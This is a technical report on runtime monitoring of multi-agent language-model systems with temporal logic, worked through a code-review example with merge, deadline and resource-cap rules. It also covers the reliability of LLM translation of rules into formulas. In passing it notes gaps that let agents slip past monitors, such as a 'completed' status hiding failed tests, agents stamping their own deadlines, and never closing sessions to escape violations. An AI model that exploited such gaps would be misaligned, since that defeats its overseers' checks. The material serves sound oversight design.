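# Runtime monitoring of multi-agent AI systems with temporal logic

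## Background: traces, temporal rules and monitors

Runtime monitoring, also called runtime verification, means checking a running system, or its log, against an exact rule about what may happen and in what order. A program called a monitor reads the record of the system's behaviour step by step and reports whether the rule is violated, satisfied or undecided. The rules are usually formulas of temporal logic, a family of formal languages with operators such as "always" and "until". Engineers first built monitors for ordinary software, distributed systems and physical devices, and researchers have recently applied them to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls, such as running a program or querying a database, and can exchange messages with other agents.

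Monitoring differs from testing and model checking, two more familiar ways of looking for faults. A tester picks inputs before release and compares the system's outputs with the expected ones. A model checker takes a mathematical model of the system and examines every execution the model allows. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, explains the contrast with model checking using L(φ), the set of all executions that obey a rule φ. Model checking determines whether every execution of the system lies in L(φ), while monitoring only determines whether one observed execution w does, that is, whether w ∈ L(φ). This is usually far easier to compute, and since it needs no model, it also works on a black box. However, a monitor can't report on executions that never took place. Testing has the same gap, and one form of it, in which a "test oracle" watches a system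 and checks its properties, is almost the same as monitoring. But a tester has to supply the inputs, whereas a monitor takes whatever the system meets in use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats verification of a whole pipeline as impractical at present when the pipeline contains a large language model, and recommends runtime verification as a complement to other assurance.

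Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic as a formal basis for reasoning about programs, and tools that checked running programs against temporal formulas came some twenty years later. In *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall that they turned to monitoring because proving safety in advance was difficult, while watching a program run seemed practical but lacked a formal framework. They presented their tool for Java programs at the first workshop on runtime verification in 2001. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor for language-model agents, applied to household robots. Yang, Raman and colleagues translated English prohibitions into temporal formulas, had a human expert verify them, and used them to stop unsafe actions before the robot took them. Work on tool calls followed in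 *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *AgentLTL* (2026), which treats each tool call as a typed event, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026). *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) addresses workflows in which several agents each know only part of what the others have done.

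### Four agents and three rules

This report uses a modified version of Bollig's example throughout. Four agents handle changes to a codebase. The Orchestrator sends each new version to two reviewers. One is the TestRunner, which runs the test suite, and the other is the Security agent, which looks for vulnerabilities. When a version seems ready, the Orchestrator proposes merging it, and the Committer decides whether it goes into the main code. The reviewers work at the same time and may send further reports after their first, so a version that passed at first can later turn out to be broken. Three rules govern the deployment.

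- Rule 1: the Committer may merge a version only if that version's tests passed and have not failed since.
- Rule 2: an acknowledgement must follow every critical security report within 60 minutes.
- Rule 3: all agents together may start at most 50 test machines in any hour.

Bollig has only a merge condition, which is stricter than Rule 1 because it also requires a clean security scan. The words "that version's" in Rule 1 are there so that an old test result doesn't license merging code that was changed after the tests passed. A monitor that only looked for a pass somewhere in the log would allow that merge. Rule 2 adds a deadline. Rule 3 applies to the group's total, because the four agents could together exceed 50 machines even if each stayed well under that number.

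### What there is to read

An event is one recorded step of an execution, such as a tool call, a tool result or a message, together with its data. A proposition is a statement that is true or false at an event, such as "the tests passed" or "this is a merge". A trace is the sequence of events an execution has produced so far. The logic represents each event only by the set of propositions that are true at it, so if AP is the set of all propositions in use, a trace is a finite sequence of subsets of AP. With several agents, it is often unclear which of two events came first, and the trace is then a partially ordered set. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, points out that a system's behavior can be described in endless ways and that choosing the events is already part of writing the rule. For example, no monitor can check Rule 1 on a log that leaves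 out failed test runs.

Some propositions describe a momentary event, such as a merge, and others describe a lasting state, such as the test status. Kannan and colleagues distinguished the two in their tool, for a reason that also applies to agents. If no observation of a merge arrives, then no merge is happening, but if no new observation of the test status arrives, the monitor should assume the status hasn't changed. A trace therefore has to carry lasting facts forward from event to event until something changes them.

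How much of an agent's behaviour can be recorded as events depends on where the monitor is attached. Kamath and colleagues describe an agent as a language model, a tool runner, and a runtime that finds tool calls in the model's text, passes them to the tool runner and puts the tool's output back into the model's input. A monitor attached to the runtime can read every call and result without access to the model's internals.

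The form of these calls is now largely standard. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Tools*), a call contains the tool's name and its arguments. The result contains free text or other content, sometimes structured data with a declared format, and a flag that marks errors in execution. The July 2026 release moved the names of the method and the tool into the request's HTTP headers so that a gateway can route and authorise calls without parsing their bodies (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Those headers might be nearly enough to check Rule 3, provided that each call to the relevant tool starts exactly one machine. Rule 1 needs the version number from the arguments and the outcome from the result. The error flag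 can't replace the outcome, because a test tool that runs properly and finds three broken tests can return a result with no error marked. The same release removed sessions from the protocol, so whoever builds the monitor needs another way to tell which calls belong to the same piece of work.

Agents can delegate work to each other through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that A2A standardises how one agent hands work to another, while MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool. The delegating agent receives messages, the finished product and a task state such as "submitted", "working", "input required", "completed" or "failed". By design, it does not receive the other agent's tools, memory or plan. Suppose the TestRunner belonged to an outside vendor. The Orchestrator's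 log would show the task going from submitted to working to completed, but not the commands the vendor's agent ran. The task could be marked "completed" even if every test had failed, because that state would mean only that the agent had finished its task.

Engineers built many earlier monitors for physical quantities such as speeds, positions and voltages. In those systems a sensor delivers a number and a proposition is a comparison. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of an event that stands for a sensor reading of 20°C or more. Physical quantities vary continuously, and Bauer and colleagues regard monitoring continuous signals as intrinsically different from observing discrete ones. Agents are easier in that respect because their tool calls and messages come one at a time, which fits the discrete steps of basic temporal logic. However, their propositions are harder to evaluate. No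 threshold settles whether a paragraph from the Security agent reports a critical flaw, so a labeller, which may be a program, a classifier or another language model, has to decide. The household robots of Yang and colleagues were an intermediate case. The agent was a language model, but in the simulated homes the monitor took its facts, such as where an object was, from the simulator. The claim that the monitor could detect any violation in advance assumed that those facts were perfect. Code review has no simulator that could supply the meaning of a message.

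### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the basic form of temporal logic. It combines propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators that refer to other points of the trace. In the table below, three operators look forward, "until" also looks forward but links two conditions, and the last two look back. The letters are common abbreviations.

| Operator | When it holds at an event | Example |
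|---|---|---|
| always p (G) | p holds at this event and every later one | No agent ever deletes the main code. |
| eventually p (F) | p holds at this event or some later one | The Orchestrator eventually answers the user. |
| next p (X) | p holds at the event directly after this one | The event after a test call is its result. |
| p until q (U) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that | The Committer makes no merge until a person approves. |
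| previously p (Y) | p held at the event directly before this one | A merge comes directly after a merge proposal. |
| p since q (S) | q held now or earlier, and p has held at every event after that, up to now | The tests have not failed since they passed. |

"Previously" refers only to the event immediately before the current one, unlike the English word. "True since p" means that p held at some point in the past, because "true" holds everywhere and puts no condition on the events in between. Similarly, "eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never holds from the current event onward.

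The standard form of "until" requires the second condition to hold eventually, so the example in the table fails if nobody ever approves, even if the Committer never merges anything. A weaker version drops this requirement and is often what people mean. For example, Yang and colleagues used "until" to formalize the instruction not to pick up a pie before putting fish in the fridge. Under the standard reading, their formula also requires the robot to put the fish in the fridge eventually, which the original instruction doesn't.

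"Next" and "previously" are fragile for a different reason. Bartocci and colleagues show that the rule "a green traffic light should be followed by a red one" breaks when the log records a pedestrian pressing the button in between. In a log that four agents write to, unrelated events like this can appear almost anywhere. "Since" tolerates them and fits Rule 1 well.

Suppose a short trace covers a single version. The tests pass at event 1, the Security agent clears the version at event 2, and the TestRunner begins a longer check at event 3. That check fails at event 4, and the Committer merges the version at event 5. The formula "not failed since passed" is true at events 1, 2 and 3. It becomes false at event 4 and is still false at event 5, so the merge breaks Rule 1. If the Committer had merged directly after event 3, it would have followed the rule, even though the check was about to fail.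 A new pass after event 4 would have made the formula true again.

Rules 2 and 3 need more than these six operators. LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them, so "within 60 minutes" needs an extension such as metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators. A limit on machines per hour requires counting over a moving window. *SoK* notes, for a similar rule about error rates, that plain past-time logic has no numeric aggregation; a finite encoding can sometimes replace aggregation, but a richer language is the more natural choice.

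### Three verdicts, during the run or after it

LTL formulas were originally statements about infinite executions, and a monitor only ever has a finite beginning of one. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) accordingly defines a monitor as a function from finite traces to three values. Bauer and colleagues fix the values by looking at how the trace u observed so far might continue:

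- violated, if no continuation of u satisfies the formula;
- satisfied, if every continuation of u satisfies it;
- undecided, in all other cases.

The verdict on "no merge until approval" is undecided until a merge or an approval occurs. If a merge comes first, the formula is violated, even if approval follows. If approval comes first, the formula is satisfied, whatever the Committer does afterwards. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report true or false before either event had occurred. Bauer and colleagues think this is misleading, because people who test a system need to know whether a property is already guaranteed or could still be violated. Some rules stay undecided for as long as they are not violated. Rule 1 applies to every merge, so even a year of correct merges does not satisfy it while the deployment can still make another. A formula's form determines whether it can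 receive a final verdict at all.

Offline monitoring checks a finished log, while online monitoring checks events as the system runs. An offline monitor can reread the log as often as it needs to, and it can treat the trace as complete. In the EAGLE system of Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, described in *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, an "eventually" whose event has not occurred by the end of the trace counts as false, and an "always" that has not been violated counts as true. An online monitor has to work incrementally, and it should use little time and memory because it is part of the running system. It can raise an alarm while there is still time to act, or prevent an action if the system waits for its verdict. The Java tool of Kannan and colleagues sent observations to a separate monitor without making the program wait, which kept delays small but meant that a verdict could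 arrive after the action had happened.

Deadlines are difficult for an online monitor because the violation is the absence of an event. Suppose the Security agent files a critical report at 14:00, and none of the four agents produces another event after 14:20. The system breaks Rule 2 at 15:00, but a monitor that takes the time only from the timestamps on incoming events cannot detect the violation, since no event arrives to show that the hour has passed. Kannan and colleagues conclude that in such a case the monitor needs its own clock, and that its verdicts then depend on further assumptions about how well the clocks agree and how long observations take to arrive.

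## Writing a rule that a finite trace can settle

To turn an English policy into a formula, one first picks the propositions. For a single version, Rule 1 needs three: "merge", and "passed" and "failed", which hold at the events where a test run ends with that result. Then one looks for the trigger, the kind of event at which the rule has something to check. In Rule 1 the trigger is a merge, and the condition at that moment is "not failed since passed". An arrow, read as "if … then", joins the two, and "always" applies the check to every event:

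always (merge → (not failed since passed))

The direction of the arrow is easy to get wrong. In a "may merge only if" rule, the merge goes on the left of the arrow. If the sides were swapped, the formula would require the Committer to merge at every event where the tests were in order, and would allow it to merge a broken version.

Without its deadline, Rule 2 becomes "always (report → eventually acknowledged)". The English wording doesn't specify whether each report needs its own acknowledgement. If the Security agent files two critical reports and the Orchestrator then sends one acknowledgement, that one acknowledgement satisfies the formula for both. Requiring a separate acknowledgement for each report means adding a report number to the events and the formula. Rule 3 doesn't fit this pattern because it limits a total instead of reacting to a trigger.

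### Which rules can receive a verdict

A rule is a safety property if every infinite trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Rule 1 is a safety property because a forbidden merge remains a violation whatever happens next. A rule is a co-safety property if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning after which nothing can break it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) call this a guarantee property in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. "The Orchestrator eventually answers the user" is an example, because one answer satisfies it permanently. A rule about a fixed step, such as "the second event is a test run", is both a safety and a co-safety property.

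Response properties, which have the form "every request is eventually answered", belong to neither. Rule 2 without its deadline is a response property, and no monitor ever reaches a final verdict on it. The short proof uses two continuations of an arbitrary finite trace u.

- Add an acknowledgement, and after it only events that are not critical reports. Every report in u now has a later acknowledgement, so the whole trace satisfies the formula.
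- Add a new critical report instead, and after it only events that are not acknowledgements. The new report stays unanswered forever, so the whole trace violates the formula.

Some continuations of the finite trace u satisfy the rule and others violate it, so the verdict after u is "undecided". Since u was arbitrary, the same holds after every finite trace.

Formulas that no finite trace can settle are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always reported "undecided".

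According to *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), Pnueli and Zaks gave the first formal definition of monitorability. A formula φ is monitorable after a finite trace u if u has a finite continuation v such that uv receives a final verdict, either violated or satisfied. Bauer and colleagues call φ monitorable if this holds after every finite trace u. That is now the usual definition, although *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) suggests that Pnueli and Zaks intended a weaker one, which requires only one such u.

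The two readings differ on mixed rules, such as "the first event is a security scan, and every critical report is eventually acknowledged". If the first event is anything else, the trace violates the rule at once. If it is a scan, only the response half remains, and the monitor can never reach a verdict. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives a formula of the same shape that is monitorable on the weaker reading but not on the usual one. In practice it is better to split such a rule and monitor only the first half, because a combined monitor that stays undecided looks as if it were still checking something.

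All safety properties are monitorable in the usual sense. Suppose φ is a safety property and u is any finite trace. If some infinite continuation of u violates φ, the violation is detectable after finitely many events, so some finite extension of u gives a final verdict of false. If no continuation violates φ, the verdict at u is already true and final. The same argument with the verdicts swapped covers co-safety properties.

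Some monitorable formulas are neither safety nor co-safety properties. One is "no agent ever deletes the main code, and the Orchestrator eventually answers the user", which has the form of an example in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*. It is monitorable because a deletion at any point would produce the verdict "violated". It isn't a safety property, because a run with no deletions and no answer violates it, but no finite beginning of that run shows the violation. It isn't a co-safety property either, because a deletion could still follow the answer.

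If the monitor for such a formula stayed undecided forever, the run might have obeyed the rule, or the Orchestrator might never have answered. For a safety property, the same result would mean that the run obeyed the rule. Bauer and colleagues show the same problem with the formula "((p or q) until r) or always p". A run of only p satisfies it and a run of only q violates it, but the monitor reports "undecided" at every event of both.

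### Repairing a response rule

The most direct repair is a deadline, which Rule 2 already has. In metric temporal logic it reads:

always (report → eventually within 60 minutes acknowledged)

This is a safety property as long as time keeps advancing in the trace. The monitor can detect a violation at the first event timestamped more than 60 minutes after an unanswered report. When the deployment is idle, that event can be a heartbeat, an artificial event that a clock writes into the trace at fixed intervals. With one heartbeat a minute, the monitor detects a missed deadline within about a minute.

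The timestamps also have to be right. Suppose the Security agent stamps a report 14:00, and the Orchestrator acknowledges it at 14:57 but has a clock that runs five minutes fast. The acknowledgement is stamped 15:02, and the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If the clock ran five minutes slow, the monitor would miss the violation when an acknowledgement was sent at 15:03. For the same reason, the agent that has to meet a deadline shouldn't stamp the events.

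Plain LTL can also express a deadline if something outside the formula tracks the time. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) does this in its mine-rover rules, where a proposition becomes true when a 60-second timer runs out. After the rover has placed an explosive, that proposition must stay false until the rover is out of the blast zone. Rule 2 could be written the same way, as "not expired until acknowledged", but it would need a separate timer for each open report, because a second report at 14:30 has its own one-hour deadline.

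Another repair is to fix a point at which the trace counts as complete. LTL over finite traces (LTLf) evaluates formulas on completed traces, as an offline monitor does with a finished log. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use this logic in ContrAgent, a system that checks the tool calls of language-model agents. While a session runs, they distinguish four situations instead of three. A formula is permanently satisfied, permanently violated, would be satisfied if the trace ended now, or would be violated if the trace ended now. One of their rules requires a confirmation after each refund. Until the confirmation occurs, the rule is in the fourth situation, and the system treats it as pending. If the session ends first, the rule is violated.

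This verdict can arrive long after the request, when it may be too late to act on it. It also requires agreement on when a session ends. A customer-service conversation has an obvious end, but four agents that maintain a codebase may run for months. They would need an artificial end, such as the Orchestrator closing work on a version, and an agent could then avoid a violation by never closing anything.

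A monitor also can't treat the trace as complete after every event, because it would flag a violation after each critical report and withdraw it when the acknowledgement came. Treating the trace as complete also changes the meaning of some formulas. "Always eventually passed" normally requires the tests to pass again and again, but on a completed finite trace it only requires them to pass at the last event.

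The remaining repair is to turn the obligation into a condition on some later action. Instead of demanding that somebody acknowledge every critical report, the rule can forbid merging while a report is open:

always (merge → not (not acknowledged since report))

The condition "not acknowledged since report" holds when there has been a report and no acknowledgement after it. Every operator inside "always" refers to the past, so the events up to each merge determine whether the condition holds there. Cohen and Peled use past-time formulas in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* because finite traces are enough to interpret them. Rule 1 already has this form, which suits a monitor that decides whether an action may run because the decision doesn't depend on later events.

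But the new rule is weaker than the old one. If the Committer never merges again, nobody has to acknowledge a critical flaw, even one in code that is already running. The new rule works only if the agents need the action it blocks. Xiao and colleagues see the same limit in FORGE, an earlier system for several agents, whose policies can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. The deadline is therefore the better repair for Rule 2, and a ban on merging could supplement it.

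### Rules about every version, and rules that count

The formulas so far deal with one version and don't tell reports apart. A real deployment handles many versions, and nobody can list them in advance, so writing a separate formula for each is not an option. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) gives events arguments and lets a formula range over them. "First-order" refers to the phrases "for every" and "there is", and "metric" refers to the time intervals. Rule 1 now reads:

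always, for every version v: merge(v) → (not failed(v) since passed(v))

The variable v does the work of the words "that version's" in the English rule, so a pass of version 7 doesn't license a merge of version 8. Rule 2 can demand a separate acknowledgement for each report r:

always, for every report r: critical(r) → eventually within 60 minutes acknowledged(r)

Variables can also stand for agents. A rule that no agent may approve a version it wrote itself would be:

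always, for every agent a and version v: approve(a, v) → not (true since wrote(a, v))

This formula doesn't list agents, so it also covers agents that join the deployment later. However, the monitor must store facts about every version and agent it has observed, and the memory required depends on the algorithm that evaluates the formula.

Rule 3 needs a count. Basic MFOTL has no operator for counting, but a fixed limit can be spelled out: there are never 51 different machines that all started within the last hour. Written in full, this takes 51 variables and 1,275 inequalities to make sure that they stand for different machines. An extension of MFOTL with aggregation, meaning operators for counts, sums and averages, is far shorter:

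always: (the number of machines m such that some agent started m within the last hour) ≤ 50

The limit applies "in any hour", so the formula counts starts over a one-hour window that moves with time. A limit on clock hours would let the agents start 50 machines at 14:55 and another 50 at 15:05. The monitor only needs to check the count when a machine starts, since nothing else can raise it.

A simpler method is to count outside the formula. ContrAgent keeps counters for each session, and its formulas contain propositions such as "at most five calls of this tool so far". Each proposition is either true or false, so the formula stays in ordinary LTLf. This is enough for a limit on one session. Rule 3 would need a counter that adds up the starts of all agents and goes down as old starts drop out of the window.

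Rule 3 counts all agents together, so its monitor needs a trace that covers all of them. Suppose the deployment runs ten copies of the TestRunner, each limited to 10 machines per hour and checked by its own monitor. All ten copies can obey that limit and still start 100 machines in an hour between them, twice what Rule 3 allows.

Combining the ten verdicts doesn't help. If every copy starts 5 machines, the total is 50 and the group obeys Rule 3. If every copy starts 10, the total is 100 and the group breaks it. The personal monitors report the same thing in both cases, so no calculation from their verdicts can tell the cases apart. Lowering each personal limit to 5 would keep these ten copies within 50, but it would also stop one copy from starting a sixth machine while the other nine were idle. It would fail as soon as somebody added an eleventh copy, and it leaves nothing for any other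 agent that starts machines. To check the rule as written, a monitor needs a joint trace that contains the starts of all agents, with timestamps it can compare. (Rules that compare separate executions with each other need more than a joint trace.)

### Letting a language model translate the rule

People who set policies for agents rarely know temporal logic, and language models can now do much of the translation. The most recent measurements come from Schön and colleagues, who published them in November 2026. They compared several translators on three sets of English sentences and counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The two strongest general-purpose models had these results:

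| Test set | Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands for a robot that visits places and moves objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Sentences about colours, with nested time conditions | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Small models that run on a laptop did much worse without special training. The best of 20 reached 57.5% on the first set, and none exceeded 38% on the other two.

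The sentences about colours came from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), which also examined what makes a sentence hard to translate. Translation succeeded less often with larger formulas and more deeply nested temporal operators, while the length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. This is encouraging for Rules 1 and 2, whose formulas are small.

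The robot commands are easier than agent policies in another way, because the models received a list of possible propositions with each sentence. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had the models choose the propositions themselves. They gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six somewhat older models, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83% correct on a single attempt and at least one correct formula in five attempts for 93% of the requirements.

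Two requirements that resemble rules for agents caused most of the trouble. One allowed a manual override except under certain conditions, and only 17% of attempts across all models were correct. The typical formula reversed the implication. In the code-review example, this mistake would turn "the Committer may merge except while a critical report is open" into "if no critical report is open, the Committer may merge", which doesn't restrict merging while a report is open. The other requirement, like a policy for several agents, set different permissions for different roles: only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could listen. The models often formalised one role and left out the other, and 27% of attempts were correct.

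Evidence on past-time rules like Rule 1 is older and more limited. Cohen and Peled rewrote 30 sentences from an existing test set in the past tense. GPT-4 translated 28 of them correctly after a prompt that explained the operators and gave three examples. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 translated 13 correctly, and it sometimes applied a "whenever" clause only to the first event. All these tests used formulas without variables, so they don't measure how well a model handles "for every version v". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls for test sets that pair each English requirement with a verified formula and with traces for checking whether the meaning is right. It suggests taking the requirements from logs of real agent deployments.

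### Checking the translation

A well-formed formula may still be the wrong one. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed output 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the intended ones. A wrong formula is especially harmful in a monitor because everything that follows from it looks rigorous. *SoK* calls this a "confidently wrong certificate", in which the formal guarantee covers the formula but not the sentence a person wrote.

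One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. Xiao and colleagues do this so that a person can review each rule. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates the comparison with a score and withholds low-scoring translations. In one rejected case, the translator had attached the time limit to "always" instead of to the "eventually" inside it. The same mistake in Rule 2 would keep all the right words but give "during the first 60 minutes, every critical report is eventually acknowledged". That version sets no deadline for any acknowledgement and ignores every report after the first hour.

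Example traces are a more concrete test, and they require no knowledge of logic. The author of the rule writes down a few short histories, decides which ones the rule should allow, and runs the monitor on them. Cohen and Peled had GPT-4 write one trace that satisfied the rule and one that violated it. Two traces are too few for Rule 1. A pass followed by a merge and a merge without any tests would both get the right verdict from a formula that only asks for a pass somewhere in the past. It is better to choose each trace so that it exposes a particular mistake:

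| Trace | Correct result | Mistake that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 passes; merge of version 1 | allowed | The formula forbids every merge. |
| Merge of version 1 | violated | The formula only asks that no test has failed. |
| Version 1 passes, then fails; merge of version 1 | violated | Any earlier pass is enough, or "always" is missing. |
| Version 1 passes, fails, passes again; merge of version 1 | allowed | One failure blocks the version forever. |
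| Version 1 passes; merge of version 2 | violated | The formula doesn't connect results with versions. |
| Version 1 passes; no merge follows | allowed | The arrow points the wrong way. |

A person should decide whether each trace satisfies or violates the rule. When Cohen and Peled asked GPT-4 for longer lists of traces, 78 of the 90 meant to satisfy their rule did, as did 85 of the 90 meant to violate it. If the same model writes both the formula and the traces, it may misread the sentence the same way twice, and the wrong formula would then pass the test.

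For rules in plain LTL, a program can also find useful traces automatically. A model translates the same sentence several times, and the program searches for a trace that one formula allows and another forbids. Comparing the formulas as text would not work, because models often write the same rule in different ways. In Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model, but only 37% of the pairs of its attempts at the same requirement had the same structure. If the program finds such a trace, the policy's author only has to say whether it should be allowed. If it finds none, the translations are equivalent, though they could still share a mistake.

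## Compiling the rule into a running monitor

A formula has to be turned into a program before it can be used to check a trace. A practical monitor keeps a summary of the past and updates it with each new event, because rereading the whole trace after every event would take about 500 billion reads on a log of one million events. Four constructions produce such monitors. They differ mainly in the summary, which can be the state of an automaton, a rewritten formula, a few bits or a set of tables.

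### An automaton with three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues compile an LTL formula into a finite-state machine. Such a machine stores only its current state, and a fixed table determines the next state from the current one and the new event. The example here is "no merge before the first test pass":

(not merge) until passed

This rule is weaker than Rule 1 because one pass permits every later merge, but its state machine is small enough to build by hand.

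The construction uses Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton moves between states as it reads events, and it accepts a trace if some sequence of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often. It may have several possible moves at a given event, or none, in which case that sequence fails.

1. Build one automaton that accepts exactly the traces that obey the rule. It waits in state A0 as long as neither a merge nor a pass occurs. A pass takes it to A1, which is accepting and which it never leaves. In A0 it has no move for a merge without a pass.
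2. Build another automaton for the negated formula, which accepts exactly the traces that break the rule. It waits in B0 in the same way, and a merge without a pass takes it to B1 for good. In B0 it has no move for a pass. Both B0 and B1 are accepting, because a trace in which no test ever passes also breaks an "until" formula.
3. In each automaton, mark the states from which an accepting run exists. Here that is all four. An automaton that can still be in a marked state after a finite trace has some continuation that it would accept.
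4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each has exactly one move per event. The usual method, the power-set construction, turns every set of old states into one new state and so tracks all the places where the old automaton could be. In this example no event allows two moves, so it is enough to add a dead state for the missing ones.
5. Run the two machines side by side. If the automaton for the rule has no marked state left, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation has none left, the verdict is "satisfied". If both still have one, the verdict is "undecided".
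6. Merge any states that behave identically.

The result has three states:

| State | Verdict | Next state after a merge without a pass | Next state after a pass | Next state after any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (A0, B0) | undecided | Broken | Met | Waiting |
| Broken (dead, B1) | violated | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Met (A1, dead) | satisfied | Met | Met | Met |

The weaker version of "until", which doesn't require a pass to ever occur, compiles to the same machine. This is because the two versions differ only on infinite traces with neither a merge nor a pass, and a finite trace can't rule out a later merge or pass.

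Marking the states made no difference in this example, but it matters when parts of a policy conflict. Suppose a policy forbids all merges after a code freeze and requires every urgent fix to be merged eventually. If an urgent fix arrives after a freeze, no continuation can obey both parts. A Büchi automaton for the whole policy might keep moving forever without accepting, but none of its remaining states would be marked, so the monitor reports "violated" as soon as the fix arrives. Separate monitors for the two parts would both stay undecided.

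A monitor that gives this early verdict can be very large. Each state of a Büchi automaton corresponds roughly to a set of subformulas that still have to hold, so a formula of length n may need about 2^n states. The power-set construction then creates a state for every set of those states, about 2^(2^n) in all. Ignoring constant factors, that is more than four billion for n = 5. A better compiler can't always avoid this, because Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas need a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size.

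Rules that people actually write have been much easier. In the public collection that Bauer and colleagues tested, the monitors that could reach a final verdict had about as many states as their formulas had symbols, and each was smaller than the two Büchi automata it came from. Bauer and colleagues attribute the very small sizes to the formulas in the collection, not to the method.

When the deterministic machine would be too large, the monitor can skip the power-set construction and store the set of states that each automaton could currently be in. This takes one bit per state and avoids the second exponential, but requires more work per event. A full table also needs a column for every combination of propositions, so ten propositions would need 1,024 columns unless the compiler groups combinations as in the table above.

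### Rewriting the formula after each event

Progression does without an automaton. After each event, it replaces the formula with a new one that says what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. It relies on equations that split a temporal operator into a part about the current event and a part about the next:

- always p = p and next (always p)
- eventually p = p or next (eventually p)
- p until q = q or (p and next (p until q))

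To process an event, the program applies these equations and replaces every proposition about the current event with "true" or "false". It then simplifies the result and removes the "next", because the following event is now the one to read. With φ as a name for "(not merge) until passed", the equation for "until" gives:

φ = passed or (not merge and next φ)

| Event | After inserting the truth values | Remaining formula |
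|---|---|---|
| Security scan | false or (true and next φ) | φ |
| Merge without a pass | false or (false and next φ) | false |
| Pass | true or (true and next φ) | true |

The three possible results correspond to the three states of the automaton. "False" means the rule is violated, "true" means it is satisfied, and anything else is normally undecided.

Other formulas change as the trace goes on. After a critical report, "always (report → eventually acknowledged)" becomes "eventually acknowledged, and always (report → eventually acknowledged)". Without simplification, each further unanswered report would add another copy of "eventually acknowledged". Barringer and colleagues prevent this in EAGLE by rewriting the formula after every event into a standard form that reduces "x and x" to "x". They prove that a formula of size m then never grows beyond the order of m·2^m. They used EAGLE to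 test a planetary rover's control program of 35,000 lines, and the first run revealed a previously unknown error in which one task failed to recognise that another had ended too early.

The simplification can also miss a verdict. After the freeze and the urgent fix, the remaining formula contains "always not merge" and "eventually merge". A simplifier that treats these as unrelated units doesn't detect the contradiction, so the monitor stays undecided until somebody merges, even though the policy can no longer be obeyed. Checking after every event whether the remaining formula can still be satisfied would detect the contradiction, but that check takes a lot of computation.

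Progression suits deployments in which rules change while the agents run, because a new formula needs no compilation. The remaining formula is also readable. If it contains "eventually acknowledged", an operator can see that an acknowledgement is still outstanding.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses progression to monitor language-model agents. A labeller decides which propositions hold, and progression checks their order. This detected violations better than asking a language model to judge the whole record, and small models used as labellers matched or beat frontier models used as judges. In controlled tests, language models became less accurate at temporal reasoning as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. Distance does not affect progression, because irrelevant events leave the stored formula unchanged.

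### One bit per subformula

Rules that only look backwards have a simpler monitor. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, describe a method they developed at NASA for testing programs. It works because the value of a past-time formula depends only on the current event and on values from the event before. For "since", the recurrence is:

p since q holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p since q" held at the previous event.

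For a single version, Rule 1 requires "merge → (not failed since passed)" at every event. This formula has six subformulas: "merge", "passed", "failed", "not failed", "not failed since passed" and the whole implication. At each event the monitor computes one bit for each subformula, from smallest to largest. In the following trace, the Committer merges a version, reverts the merge after a longer check fails, and then merges the same version again.

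| Event | passed | failed | merge | not failed since passed | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| 2. The Security agent clears the version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| 3. The Committer merges the version | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | holds, merge allowed |
| 4. A longer check fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | holds |
| 5. The Committer reverts the merge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | holds |
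| 6. The Committer merges the version again | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | violated, merge refused |

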